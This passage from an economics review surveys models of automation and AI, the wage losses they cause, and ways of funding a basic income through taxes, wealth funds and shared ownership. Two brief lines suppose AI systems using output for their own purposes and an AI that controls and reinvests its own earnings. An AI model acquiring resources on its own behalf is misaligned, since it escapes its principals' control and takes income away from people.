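The inner bracket combines machines and routine workers. Jaimovich and colleagues set ν at 0.47, which makes the two easy to swap. If automated work becomes 1% cheaper relative to routine workers, firms raise the ratio of automated work to routine work by about 1.9%. Setting ς at −2.1 makes professionals hard to replace with either machines or routine workers, so professionals become more valuable as firms add machines.

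A simpler version shows how output can rise while a low-skilled wage falls. Suppose ν is 0.5, ς is −1, the two weights are equal, and K and M stay fixed and drop out. Call the combined routine work Z. Then

Z = (√X + √R)² and Q = 2 / (1/N + 1/Z).

There is one unit each of professional and routine labour, and automation capital rises from 0.25 to 1. Z rises from 2.25 to 4, and output from 1.38 to 1.60. The routine wage is the extra output from a little more routine labour:

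wage = ½ · (Q/Z)² · (√X + √R)/√R.

This is ½ × 0.38 × 1.5 = 0.28 before automation and ½ × 0.16 × 2 = 0.16 afterwards. The last term rises from 1.5 to 2 because machines make each routine worker better at adding to Z. But Z is now so plentiful that each unit is worth less than half as much as before.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.38 | 1.60 | +16% |
| Wage of routine workers | 0.28 | 0.16 | −44% |
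| Wage of professionals | 0.96 | 1.28 | +34% |
| Income of automation capital | 0.14 | 0.16 | +13% |

Labour as a whole receives 90% of output before and after automation, so a government that watched only the labour share would miss the harm to routine workers.

The full model has smaller effects. Jaimovich and colleagues lower the price of automation capital by 68%, as much as it fell between 1989 and 2017. Routine employment falls by 10%, more than half of the actual decline. People who started in routine jobs lose the equivalent of 9.4% of consumption if they stay in them, 3.4% if they move to manual service work and 4.8% if they leave the labour force. People already in manual service jobs gain 3%. Professionals gain 27%, partly because they own all the firms in the model.

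### Retraining, targeted payments and a basic income

Jaimovich and colleagues then compare five policies with the same total cost, each funded by higher taxes on professionals. The table gives the long-run change in output and the change in each group's welfare, including the transition. People are counted in the group they belonged to when the policy began.

| Policy | Output | Routine workers | Manual service workers | Outside the labour force | Professionals | Average |
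|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | −0.24% | +0.32% | +0.30% | +0.80% | −0.50% | +0.17% |
| Higher payments to people outside the labour force | −0.46% | +0.56% | +0.37% | +2.32% | −1.34% | +0.33% |
| Lower taxes on low-skilled workers | 0 | +0.46% | +0.55% | 0 | −0.36% | +0.10% |
| Training for manual service work | +0.72% | −0.20% | −2.29% | +0.32% | +1.09% | +0.06% |
| College for able routine workers | +0.44% | +1.38% | +0.38% | +0.01% | −1.06% | +0.14% |

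Higher payments to people outside the labour force are the closest policy to unemployment insurance in this comparison, because nobody in this model is unemployed. People can always find work at the going wage, unlike in the group's separate study with job search. These payments raise average welfare twice as much as a basic income does, but they also reduce output twice as much. They increase the number of people outside the labour force by 3%, compared with 0.4% for the basic income, because people lose the payment when they take a job.

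Retraining raises output but does not benefit everyone. Training people outside the labour force for manual service work raises the welfare of those who find such work by 5.7%. But they compete with the people already doing it, whose wages fall by about 2%. Professionals gain because the government supports fewer people, so they pay less tax. Sending able routine workers to college hurts professionals, who face more competition, but everyone else gains at least slightly.

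The figures for retraining depend on assumptions about how well it works. Jaimovich and colleagues assume a permanent rise of 14.4% in trainees' productivity, based on a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance. In an appendix, they assume instead that the new skills fade, which shrinks the welfare effects.

The results are of little use for judging a basic income large enough to live on. Each policy costs the equivalent of 0.13% of GDP a year, which today would pay each American adult about $150. A payment of $12,000 would need a far larger tax rise, and the harm from a tax grows faster than its rate. But people's abilities never change in this model, so they face no future wage risk for a basic income to insure against, and all of its benefit comes from moving money from professionals to everyone else.

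### A growing share of tasks

Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, turn the task-based view of production into an equation. If machines do a share s of the tasks, output is

Y = [s^(1/σ)·(a·K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)^(1/σ)·(b·L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here a and b measure how productive machines and people are at their tasks, and σ measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another. Ordinary technical progress raises a, making machines better at the tasks they already do, whereas automation raises s. All workers in the model are alike, so it cannot represent differences in skill.

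Atolia and colleagues prove that automation always lowers the labour share in the long run. Wages can still rise, as a worked example shows. Suppose σ is 0.5, hours are fixed and people are equally good at every task. Machines do 30% of tasks, at a cost of 0.64 per unit of work compared with 1.18 for a person. An invention then lets machines do 40%.

| | Before | Just after the invention | Long run |
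|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done by machines | 30% | 37% | 40% |
| Capital | 100 | 100 | 162 |
| Output | 100 | 102 | 122 |
| Wage | 100 | 85 | 109 |
| Labour share | 76% | 63% | 68% |

At first there aren't enough machines for all the tasks they could do. Firms bid up the price of machines until a machine costs as much as a person, which happens when they have automated 37% of tasks. Output barely rises, and wages fall by 15%. The high return then leads owners to build more machines until the return falls back to its old level. People now do fewer tasks, but far more capital supports each one, and wages end up 9% higher than at the start. In the long run, wages fall only if people were unusually good at the tasks that machines took over.

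Atolia and colleagues use their model to ask which taxes workers would vote for if they formed the majority. Workers own no capital and spend everything they earn, while a small group of entrepreneurs owns all the machines. The revenue can fund a payment that goes to workers only, which Atolia and colleagues call a partial basic income. In the long run, workers would choose

tax on wages = g, tax on capital = g + p/r, payment = p·K,

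where g is the share of output that the government spends on services, p is the rate at which workers discount the future and r is what firms pay to use a unit of capital. Suppose g is 20%, p is 4%, r is 15% and capital is worth 2.5 years of output. Workers would then tax wages at 20% and capital income at 47%, and pay themselves 10% of GDP, which is about what $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost. More automation would not change these tax rates, but it would increase the capital stock and so the payment.

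During the transition, workers choose lower capital taxes and smaller payments, even though they are the people whom automation hurts. The payment in any year is

payment = (p + growth of workers' consumption − growth of capital) × K.

If workers' consumption grows by 2% a year and capital by 5%, the payment falls from 4% of the capital stock to 1%. Workers accept this because faster investment raises their future wages and payments.

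Compared with leaving taxes fixed, this choice raises workers' welfare by 0.7% and entrepreneurs' by 21.6%. Workers give up money now to have more later, so their net gain is small. Entrepreneurs pay less tax and own more capital, with no offsetting loss.

The study's formula for hours exaggerates how much a payment discourages work. If people without a payment would work a third of their time, each dollar they receive lowers their take-home earnings by 67 cents, compared with 42 cents for American lottery winners. Workers in the model also face no risk of losing their own job, so a larger payment during the transition has no insurance value to them. Both assumptions make a basic income look less attractive to workers than it probably would be.

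### Can a basic income make automation good for everyone?

Benzell and Ye, in *Well-designed UBI can make automation welfare-improving for all US workers*, reach the most favourable result in this literature. Their model divides the world into 17 regions, with three skill groups and 101 generations alive each year. Firms choose between an older technology and a newer one that uses more capital and more high-skilled work. If automation continues at its pace since 1980, American GDP is about 5% higher in 2050 than it would be without new automation, but low-skilled workers are worse off.

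The basic income in their model pays $250 a month in 2025 and $650 a month in 2050, in 2017 dollars. Government borrowing and a progressive income tax fund it, and its cost peaks at 5.1% of GDP. The basic income raises the welfare of young low-skilled workers by about 10%, which leaves them exactly as well off as they would have been without automation. Middle- and high-skilled workers lose from the higher taxes but still do better than they would have without automation.

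Much of the difference between the two results arises because Benzell and Ye compare their basic income with a world without automation, while Daruich and Fernández compare automated economies with and without a basic income. Measured Daruich and Fernández's way, Benzell and Ye's basic income also leaves everyone in the middle- and high-skilled groups worse off, and it lowers GDP by 2.5%. Benzell and Ye's result shows that the winners from automation could compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

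This can happen in the small economy with one professional and one routine worker. Automation left the routine worker 0.124 worse off and the professional 0.32 better off. If a tax of 0.248 on the professional funds a payment of 0.124 to each of them, the routine worker recovers the loss and the professional is still 0.197 better off than before automation. This works as long as the tax doesn't discourage too much work.

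Other modeling choices also contribute to Benzell and Ye's result. The payment starts small and grows with the gains from automation, peaking at about half the cost of $1,000 a month for every adult. Borrowing, which Daruich and Fernández rule out, defers part of the cost. Capital can also cross borders, so foreign investors can fill some of the gap when Americans save less.

When investors move their money to countries that automate, their own countries lose capital and output. By 2050, automation elsewhere lowers Mexico's capital stock by 9.2% and its GDP by 3.6%. An American basic income would not help Mexican workers.

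"A gain for everyone" also overstates the result for young low-skilled Americans, who only break even. Nobody is proposing to ban automation worldwide, so a government deciding whether to introduce a basic income would learn more from comparing it with other ways of helping the same people.

### Automation and saving

A basic income weakens precautionary saving, so its effect on capital depends on how much of that saving is due to automation. Greater risk gives people a reason to save more, as in Daruich and Fernández's experiment. But automation also reduces the income of people who might have saved, and it can make existing machines obsolete.

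*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) combines these forces in a version of the Aiyagari model. Households move at random between low-skilled and high-skilled work. Automation cuts low-skilled pay and raises high-skilled pay, and firms choose how much to automate. The table compares each long-run economy with one that has no automation.

| | Adverse case | Productivity-led case |
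|---|---|---|
| Capital | −20% | +63% |
| Output | −22% | +44% |
| Total consumption | −51% | +18% |
| Labour income of a low-skilled worker | −78% | −26% |
| Labour income of a high-skilled worker | +42% | +89% |

In the adverse case, the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year rises from 6% to 19%, so households would have to save far more to keep the capital stock constant. In the productivity-led case, it rises to only 7%, and automation raises productivity more. Bayraktar has no data on how quickly AI makes older equipment obsolete, so the two cases are illustrations rather than forecasts.

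The outcome also depends on how automation affects low-skilled workers' chances of becoming high-skilled. In the adverse case, automation makes this harder. If it made this easier instead, at the same level of automation, capital would be 42% higher. Who owns the profits from automation matters much less for total capital, which rises by only 3% when the share going to American households increases from zero to 60%.

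Even in the productivity-led case, low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less than they would without automation, although total consumption is 18% higher. Making up their loss with an equal payment to every household would cost about 7% of output, before counting any effect of the taxes needed to fund it. Bayraktar doesn't simulate this policy. He also compares only long-run economies, so his results leave out the years in which people lose their jobs and use up their savings.

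Bayraktar also tries to judge which case fits the United States in 2026, and places it near the boundary, slightly on the adverse side. This is weak evidence, because the result assumes that workers exposed to AI lose 2.5 cents for every dollar of profit AI creates. At 2.1 cents, the United States would fall on the other side.

### How fast, and whose jobs

Nearly all these studies assume that automation takes decades, as it has in the past.

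| Study | Pace of automation | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Daruich and Fernández | The risk jumps at once, but job losses spread over 24 to 28 years | Workers without a degree |
| Jaimovich and colleagues | 28 years, already over when the policies begin | Routine workers |
| Atolia and colleagues | Based on the fall in the labour share over four decades | All workers alike |
| Benzell and Ye | The same pace as since 1980 | Low-skilled workers |
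| Bayraktar | None, as it compares only long-run economies | Low-skilled workers |

In Daruich and Fernández's most extreme case, about 1.3% of workers lose their work each year. In Jaimovich and colleagues' study, the price of automation capital fell by about 4% a year. These speeds fit the calm American labour market so far, but they fit the spread of AI much less well. According to surveys that Bayraktar cites, about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT. In the Anthropic scenario with the largest effect, the labour share falls by 15 percentage points by 2030, more than the official measure has fallen since 2000, and none of these models covers change that fast.

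The models are probably also wrong about who loses from automation. Four of the five treat professional or high-skilled work as safe, but AI exposure in the United States is concentrated among better-paid graduates, and white-collar employment has been shrinking. If AI replaced professionals, a modeller would have to move the automation capital in Jaimovich and colleagues' equation from beside R to beside N, and professionals' wages would fall. A basic income would then protect graduates too. But the taxpayers who fund it in most of these models would be earning less, so more of the money would have to come from the owners of AI.

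The speed of automation matters for a basic income because the gains go mainly to people who cannot adjust. In Daruich and Fernández's 2021 draft, living adults benefit because their education and savings are already settled, while children lose because they could have prepared. If automation took ten years instead of thirty, many of today's teenagers would also finish an education meant for jobs that no longer existed, which would put more people in the adults' position. But the tax base would also shrink faster, so it is unclear from the models whether the payment would be better or worse overall.

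Fast automation also makes the voting result of Atolia and colleagues hard to believe. If capital grew by 8% a year and workers' consumption by 2%, the paper's formula would give a payment of −2% of the capital stock. This means that workers with no savings, whose wages had just fallen, would vote to tax themselves to pay for more machines.

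## Paying for the transfer from the gains of automation

In most of the models in the previous section, the government pays for a basic income by taxing people who still earn wages. That becomes harder if automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines and software. Taxes on labour supply two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to Wenger's RAND brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026). MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective US tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. At those rates, the government loses about 20 cents for each dollar of income that moves from an employee to the owner of a program, and it may also have to support the employee.

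### How fast the tax base shrinks

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and capital owners 40. The government spends 15 on public services and 10 on a basic income. A 30% tax on wages raises 18, so a tax on capital income has to raise the other 7. In Anthropic's scenario with the largest effect, the labour share falls from 60% to 45% and output grows by a third. The table separates these two changes and assumes that nobody works or invests less because of the taxes.

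| | Before | Lower labour share, no growth | Growth, same spending | Growth, spending grows too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 133 | 133 |
| Wages | 60 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Capital income | 40 | 55 | 73 | 73 |
| Government spending | 25 | 25 | 25 | 33 |
| Revenue from the 30% wage tax | 18 | 13.5 | 18 | 18 |
| Required tax on capital income | 17.5% | 20.9% | 9.5% | 20.9% |

The fall in the labour share raises the required tax on capital from 17.5% to 20.9%. Growth can cut it to 9.5%, but only if services and the basic income stay the same size while the economy grows by a third. If both keep pace with output, growth doesn't lower the tax.

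*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the same problem for the European Union, using tax rates of 37.0% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 percentage points of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services such as schools and hospitals. Output grows by 12%, and the labour share falls by about 4.5 points. Because the tax rate on capital income is 17.4 points lower, this shift costs the government 0.79% of output. Public services also become slightly more expensive relative to other goods, which brings the total increase in the deficit to 0.87% of output. The increase is more than three times as large in Slovakia and Greece, where the gap between the tax rates is wide, as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

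That result assumes that public services grow as people demand more of them. If the government provided the same services as before, the deficit would shrink by 1.54% of output. Either way, the effect is small compared with the cost of giving every American adult $1,000 a month, which would be 10% of GDP. With moderate automation, the cost of the basic income is a much bigger problem than the shrinking tax base.

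The tax base becomes the main problem if the labour share collapses. The economists Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + ε·s),

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, and 37% when it is 45%. When the labour share is 10%, the maximum is 9.5%, so even a tax of 95% on all wages could not fund a basic income worth 10% of GDP.

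In *Automation and Taxation*, Hötte, Koutroumpis and Theodorakopoulos (2023) found that the spread of robots was associated with lower tax revenue before 2007, but that this link weakened after 2008. For information and communication technology, the link was weak but lasted through the whole period.

### Nayebi's condition

Many supporters of a basic income hope that AI rents, the profits from AI above the ordinary return on the capital invested, will grow large enough to pay for it. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) derives a formula for how capable AI would have to be to fund a basic income without new taxes or new kinds of jobs. Nayebi uses "rents" more broadly, for all the income from automated capital, including the ordinary return.

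In the model, machines do a fixed share a of all tasks and people do the rest. The tasks depend on one another, so slow progress in one holds back the others. Households save a constant share of output, which keeps the capital stock at k years of output in the long run. The capability of AI is γ, which is 1 today. Owners of automated capital then receive this share of output:

R = (a·γ)^(1/σ) · (A·k)^(1 − 1/σ),

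where A is the general level of productivity and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. The government receives a share Θ of this income, after a fraction c has gone on running costs. It can pay a basic income worth a share b of output if Θ·(1 − c)·R is at least b. Solving for γ gives the threshold:

γ* = (1/a) · [b / (Θ·(1 − c))]^σ · (A·k)^(1 − σ).

Nayebi sets a at 0.42, σ at 0.66, k at about 3.3, A at about 1.07 and b at 0.11, which is the cost of giving every American adult $12,000 a year. Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5%, roughly the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits, and c at 60%, based on an estimate that OpenAI keeps about 40% of its revenue after direct costs. These values give a threshold of 5.6, which Nayebi reports as AI that is 5 to 6 times as productive as earlier automation. AI would cross the threshold by about 2028 if its capability doubled every year, or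 by about 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

The next table applies the formula to other values of Θ and c. Its last column gives b / (Θ·(1 − c)), the share of output that owners of automated capital would have to receive.

| Government's share of AI income | Share lost to running costs | Required capability | Owners' income as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 50% | 4.8 | 152% |
| 14.5% | 60% | 5.6 | 190% |
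| 14.5% | 75% | 7.6 | 303% |
| 33% | 50% | 2.8 | 67% |
| 33% | 75% | 4.4 | 133% |
| 100% | 50% | 1.3 | 22% |
| 100% | 75% | 2.1 | 44% |

Nayebi's main result is impossible because it requires owners of capital to receive 190% of the economy's output. The proof omits the check that this share, R, stays below 100%, a limit the formula reaches when γ is about 3.6. At today's tax rate and with these running costs, no level of AI capability could fund the basic income, so the forecasts of 2028 to 2052 have no basis. Even without the running costs, which companies deduct before paying profit tax, owners would have to receive 76% of output.

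The formula also represents better AI as a higher γ, the weight of automated tasks in production. This doesn't make any machine more productive, so a higher γ lowers output if capital and labour stay the same. Nayebi chose this because the usual approach, in which each machine does more work, lowers the owners' share instead of raising it. When tasks depend on one another, better machines make machine work plentiful and cheap, which reduces what the owners earn as a share of output. With Nayebi's own numbers, machines that were 5.6 times as productive would cut that share from 14% to about 6%.

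A simpler calculation avoids both problems. To pay for a basic income worth 11% of output, a government needs 27.5% of all capital income if owners receive 40% of output, and 20% if they receive 55%. But some of that income has to replace worn-out capital, which takes about 18% of output in Nayebi's numbers. If owners receive 55% of output, that leaves 37% of output, which the government would have to tax at about 30%, on top of the taxes that pay for everything else it does.

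### Competition among AI firms

Nayebi's threshold is lower when fewer firms sell AI, because they charge more and make more profit to tax. With the values above, it is 3.4 for a monopoly, 4.9 for three equal firms, 5.4 for ten and 5.6 under perfect competition. The direction makes sense, but the numbers again rest on the impossible assumption that a monopolist's profit equals the economy's entire output. If companies and consumers spent 5% of GDP on AI and half of that were profit, a 33% tax on the profit would raise about 0.8% of GDP.

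A monopoly also makes AI more expensive, so fewer firms use it and output is lower, an effect Nayebi leaves out. Jackson and Kanik (2026) include it in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, which models three groups of workers: those whom AI can replace, those who help build it, and everyone else, such as nurses and teachers. When AI first spreads, a monopolist's profit grows more slowly than the income that replaceable workers lose, so a tax on profit alone can't compensate them. The government must also tax the people who build AI, whose wages are rising, until the profit is large enough to cover the compensation.

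Forcing the monopolist to charge a competitive price, or taxing away all of its profit, always leaves the builders better off after tax. Allowing a monopoly in order to tax it is therefore a poor way to fund a basic income. However, Jackson and Kanik assume that everyone works fixed hours, so taxing wages does not reduce output in their model.

The tax on the builders depends on what the government promises. If the government only keeps replaceable workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate rises at first and then falls because the builders' wages grow. If it gives every worker an equal share of the gains, the rate keeps rising as AI improves. A basic income that grows with the economy is closer to the second promise.

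### Who pays each tax

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares ways of funding a basic income as AI improves. In its framework, production needs hardware, such as computers and robots, and instructions from people or AI software. If software can eventually do all cognitive work, copies of it become plentiful and hardware becomes the scarce input, so nearly all income goes to the owners of hardware.

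| Tax | Who pays | Effect on inequality at first | Effect if AI can do all essential work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | People who still earn wages | Depends on who earns the wages | Disappears, as wages become a tiny share of income |
| AI software, for example per unit of text processed | Owners of a few AI companies | Possibly larger than that of a capital tax | Disappears, as software's share of income shrinks |
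| Capital, including computers and robots | Owners of capital | Large reduction | Large reduction |
| Consumption | Everyone, including people living on the payment | Smaller reduction | Smaller reduction |

The framework does not specify how wages and prices respond, so the second column shows who pays the tax at first, who may not be the one who ends up worse off. An AI company could pass a tax on software to its customers by raising prices. A tax on capital would also hurt workers if firms bought fewer machines. The ranking is more convincing for the long run, since no government can raise much from a share of income that has almost vanished.

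Korinek and Lockwood are less keen on a general capital tax. They prove that, in their model, a government could replace a tax on the ordinary return to capital with a consumption tax and make some people better off and nobody worse off. But the rate would have to be high. They calculate that replacing all current American taxes would require a consumption tax of about 37.5%. By the same arithmetic, adding a basic income worth 10% of GDP would raise the rate to about 52.5%, which would give people a strong reason to hide purchases and sales from the government.

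They would also tax rents heavily, because a company that makes far more than its investors required would have made the investment for a smaller return. But it is difficult to tell rents from the returns on a risky investment that succeeded. Suppose ten firms each invest $10 billion in AI, nine fail, and the tenth earns $100 billion. The winner seems to have made $90 billion in profit, but the ten together only got their money back. If the government taxed away the $90 billion, hardly anyone would fund the next ten attempts.

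If AI systems used most of what the economy produced for their own purposes, a tax on human consumption would not reach that output. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best tax on AI capital would then be about 4% of its value a year, the rate at which people discount the future. In the model of Atolia and colleagues, workers would choose to pay themselves the same share of the capital stock in the long run.

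### Why the payment should grow with output

A payment fixed in dollars would shrink relative to a fast-growing economy until it mattered little. If GDP grew by 5% a year, a payment worth 10% of GDP would be worth 5% after 14 years. Raising it with prices would preserve what it buys, but its recipients would still fall behind everyone else. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* recommends tying the payment to total output or, if a capital tax funds it, to capital income. The payment and the revenue then grow together, so the tax rate can stay the same.

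Bastani and colleagues find that if benefits follow prices or wages instead of output, the government saves more than automation adds to the deficit. But the incomes of people who live on the benefits then grow more slowly than the economy.

A payment tied to output also falls in a recession, when people need it most. A 3% drop in GDP would cut a $12,000 annual payment by $360, unless the government based the payment on average GDP over several years. A payment tied to profits would be even less stable. Owners of capital would also have a reason to lobby for a rule that made the payment grow more slowly than their profits.

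### Taxing AI and robots as such

Economists first studied robot taxes mainly as a way to reduce inequality. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, found that a government should tax robots only until today's routine workers retire, because these workers can no longer change occupation. Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* also concentrates on how robots change wages in different occupations, and takes the government's revenue needs as given. A tax that should disappear within a generation is poorly suited to funding a permanent basic income.

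*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a model of the American economy. In the model, after machines become more productive, the best tax on robots is zero and the best tax on capital income is small. The paper compares only long-run outcomes, so it doesn't cover the years in which Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a robot tax.

AI could change the answer because it competes with office workers. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the government wants to move money from better-paid workers to the others, but it can't observe who could do which job. If it taxes high earners too heavily, they can work less and pass as low earners. As long as office workers are paid more, AI narrows the pay gap, so the best policy subsidises AI and taxes other capital. Once AI has made manual work better paid,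 the policy reverses, and the government should tax AI. The economists describe this as the point at which office workers start to consider manual jobs.

They also show that a basic income doesn't change these conclusions, because everyone receives the same amount whichever job they do. However, the argument shows only whether AI should be taxed or subsidized, and doesn't include a tax rate or an estimate of revenue.

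A single tax may not both raise money and protect jobs. In the adverse case of Bayraktar's model, a tax on automation high enough to stop it raises nothing, because there is no automation left to tax. A tax on profits can raise money, but according to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), it doesn't change how much a firm chooses to automate, because it takes the same share of the profit from every choice.

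Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI only when consumers buy it, using existing sales tax systems. The tax would apply to a family's chatbot subscription but not to a hospital's computers. Taxing AI that firms use to make other things would discourage investment, and they think such a tax makes sense only if AI systems themselves come to dominate the economy.

A tax on AI also needs a definition of AI. An accounting program and an AI agent can both replace a bookkeeper, and a company would describe its software in whatever way lowered its tax. Governments could instead tax things that are easier to measure, as some proposals covered in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* recommend. Electricity use is already metered, and land can't be moved abroad to avoid a tax. But land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, so even a tax that took all of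 it would cover less than half of a basic income worth 10% of GDP. Another proposal would require companies to buy permits before they build computers or robots, and would distribute the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". The permits would be harder to evade than a tax on profits.

The simplest alternative is to narrow the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital, which is why automation shrinks the tax base in Bastani and colleagues' calculations. If the rates were equal, a falling labour share would not reduce government revenue, and the tax system would not need to define a robot. According to Bastani and colleagues, Kleven and Zidar (2026) find in *Automation and Optimal Taxation* that automation calls for a more progressive tax on labour. That would help low-paid workers, but it could not replace the revenue lost when wages disappear.

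### Owning the machines instead of taxing them

A government could own part of companies instead of taxing their profits. A public wealth fund would hold shares and pay everyone an equal dividend. Universal basic capital would give each person a direct right to part of the income from capital. A 20% stake in a company and a 20% tax on its profits raise the same amount if the company pays out everything it earns. But a shareholder receives the dividend even if the company books its profits in a tax haven, where the government may not be able to tax them.

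A fund earning 4% a year would need $81 trillion, about two and a half times American GDP, to provide the $3.24 trillion a year that a full basic income of $1,000 a month requires. All the private buildings, equipment and software in the country were worth $68 trillion at the end of 2023, according to the official figure that Nayebi cites. At the same return, a fund that owned a tenth of them would pay each adult about $1,000 a year, roughly as much as Alaska's dividend. If AI made capital much more valuable, the same stake would pay much more.

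If the fund buys its shares at the market price, it pays in advance for the profits investors already expect, and it gains only if AI profits exceed those expectations. The purchase is still useful as insurance, because the shares would pay most in the future in which AI displaces the most workers. The government could also require large companies to hand over new shares each year. At 2.5% a year, the tax rate in Altman's 2021 essay, the public would own about 22% of each company after ten years. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, as they would with a tax.

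A fund that held only shares of AI developers would be risky. If the developers compete fiercely, the gains go to their customers and to the makers of scarce hardware, and a person who loses a job to AI might own a share in a company that makes no money. Young companies also tend to reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends. A fund that held shares in the whole economy would be more likely to own the companies that gain.

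*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* favours universal basic capital because it makes ownership more equal and because the payments rise automatically with the capital stock. People must not be able to sell their shares, because those with rent to pay would often do so and ownership would soon be concentrated again. But a share that nobody can sell or borrow against gives a poor household little besides its dividend, so it is much like a basic income that varies unpredictably.

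### Profits that leave the country

Capital moves between countries more easily than people do, so if one country taxed it heavily to fund a basic income, companies could build their next data centre or report their profits elsewhere. The survey of redistributive policies therefore concludes that taxes on capital and shared ownership would work better if governments cooperated. It also covers a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales in a country, since a company can move its headquarters more easily than its customers.

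Sales matter even more to countries that have no AI firms. If a call centre in such a country replaced its staff with an American company's software, local workers would lose their wages and the software's profit would go abroad. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreign investors supply all the extra capital, automation increases the deficit even when the government does not expand its services. Income paid to foreigners escapes the consumption tax, and it also escapes the capital tax if governments tax people where they live instead of where they earn the income.

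Income inequality might fall in a country that owns no share of the AI companies, because its rich people would earn none of the profits from AI, but the country as a whole would be poorer. Its government could still tax the use of AI services. If its people and companies spent 5% of GDP on them, a 20% tax would raise about 1% of GDP, a tenth of what a basic income of 10% of GDP needs. Local customers would probably bear part of the tax through higher prices. A public fund could buy shares in foreign AI companies, but poor countries have the least money to invest. Paying their people a basic income from the gains of AI would therefore require transfers from the countries that own it, and no government has committed to that.

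An AI system that controlled its own earnings would affect every country as a foreign owner would. The survey includes a case in which such an AI reinvests its income in more computers and robots, so human incomes shrink as a share of a growing economy. National tax revenue would then depend on whether governments could still enforce their taxes.

### Whether the payments would last

Once automation has weakened the threat of a strike, a government has less reason to keep paying a basic income. Atolia and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the government always does what the majority of workers vote for.

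*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) assumes the opposite, that the government represents the owners of capital. Workers can revolt, and a revolt becomes more likely as automation raises the owners' share of income. The government can slow automation, share some of the income through the tax system, or repress political action. Repression allows more automation, which increases inequality and makes repression still more useful to the owners. The owners prefer repression to sharing unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or the country has very little capital.

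Acemoglu and colleagues also show that in a democracy, the growth of capital makes owners more willing to support a coup. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how likely a coup is in any particular country, but it gives reason to doubt that owners would keep paying a basic income merely to prevent unrest.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend setting up wealth funds and universal basic capital before AI displaces most workers, so that people acquire their claims while employers and governments still need their labour. Shares in individual accounts may be safer than a central fund, because a government would have to take property from every voter to get them back. The government could still tax the dividends, or allow companies to issue new shares to other investors until the public's stake was worth very little.

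## Whether a basic income changes how much firms automate

Nearly all the models so far take the pace of automation as given. But a basic income could make firms either more or less likely to replace people with machines. Suppose a call centre pays its staff $18 an hour, and software could do the same work for the equivalent of $19. If a basic income lets people turn down badly paid jobs, the centre may have to offer $20, and the software becomes the cheaper choice. The opposite could happen if unemployed people currently lose their benefits when they take a job. They would keep a basic income, so more of them would apply, and the centre would have less reason to buy the software.

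Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. Bernhard and colleagues, who ran the German pilot, show that in job-search models a basic income can raise or lower employment and shift the gains from a job towards either workers or employers.

### Robots, vacancies and college

Both effects can occur in Hansak's model of the American economy. Each period lasts six months and has four steps:

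1. People aged 21 decide whether to go to college. Graduates work in a sector where every job needs a person. Everyone else works in a sector where a robot can do the job instead.
2. Each firm in the non-college sector draws a random price for a robot and buys it if the robot's expected profits exceed that price.
3. Other firms pay to advertise vacancies, which they fill faster when unemployed people search harder.
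4. When a firm and a worker meet, they bargain over the wage and the hours. Workers with a better income while unemployed can hold out for more.

A robot has an 8% chance of breaking down every six months, and firms discount future profits by 0.8% over the same period. A robot that earns a steady profit π every six months is therefore worth

π / [1 − (1 − 0.08)/(1 + 0.008)] ≈ 11.5π.

Robot prices are spread evenly over a range, so if this value falls by 5%, firms buy 5% fewer robots.

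Hansak replaces unemployment benefits and the income tax with a negative income tax that pays people without work 60% of the median income and takes 65 cents of every dollar earned. The table compares the long-run economies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who go to college | 31% | 22.6% |
| Unemployment, non-college sector | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Unemployment, college sector | 5.1% | 4.4% |
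| Average hours, non-college sector | 100 | 76.4 |
| Price of the non-college sector's goods | 100 | 92.2 |
| Price of the college sector's goods | 100 | 107.7 |
| Output | 100 | 79.5 |
| Share of non-college jobs done by robots | 35% | 34.4% |

In Hansak's model, a basic income barely reduces automation. The abstract also reports that employment increases, but overall unemployment rises from 7% to 8.1%. Employment grows only in the non-college sector, from about 64% to 70% of the workforce, because fewer people get a degree.

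Hansak gives two reasons for the fall in automation: unemployed people search harder because they lose less when they find work, and the return on robots falls because the goods they make become cheaper. For this reform, the results support only the second, since people in the non-college sector search less and work 24% fewer hours. The final product combines the two sectors' goods with equal weights, so the price changes imply that output falls by about 14% in the non-college sector and 26% in the college sector. Goods that robots can make become relatively plentiful, so their price drops. In this model, a basic income slows automation mainly by discouraging people from going to college.

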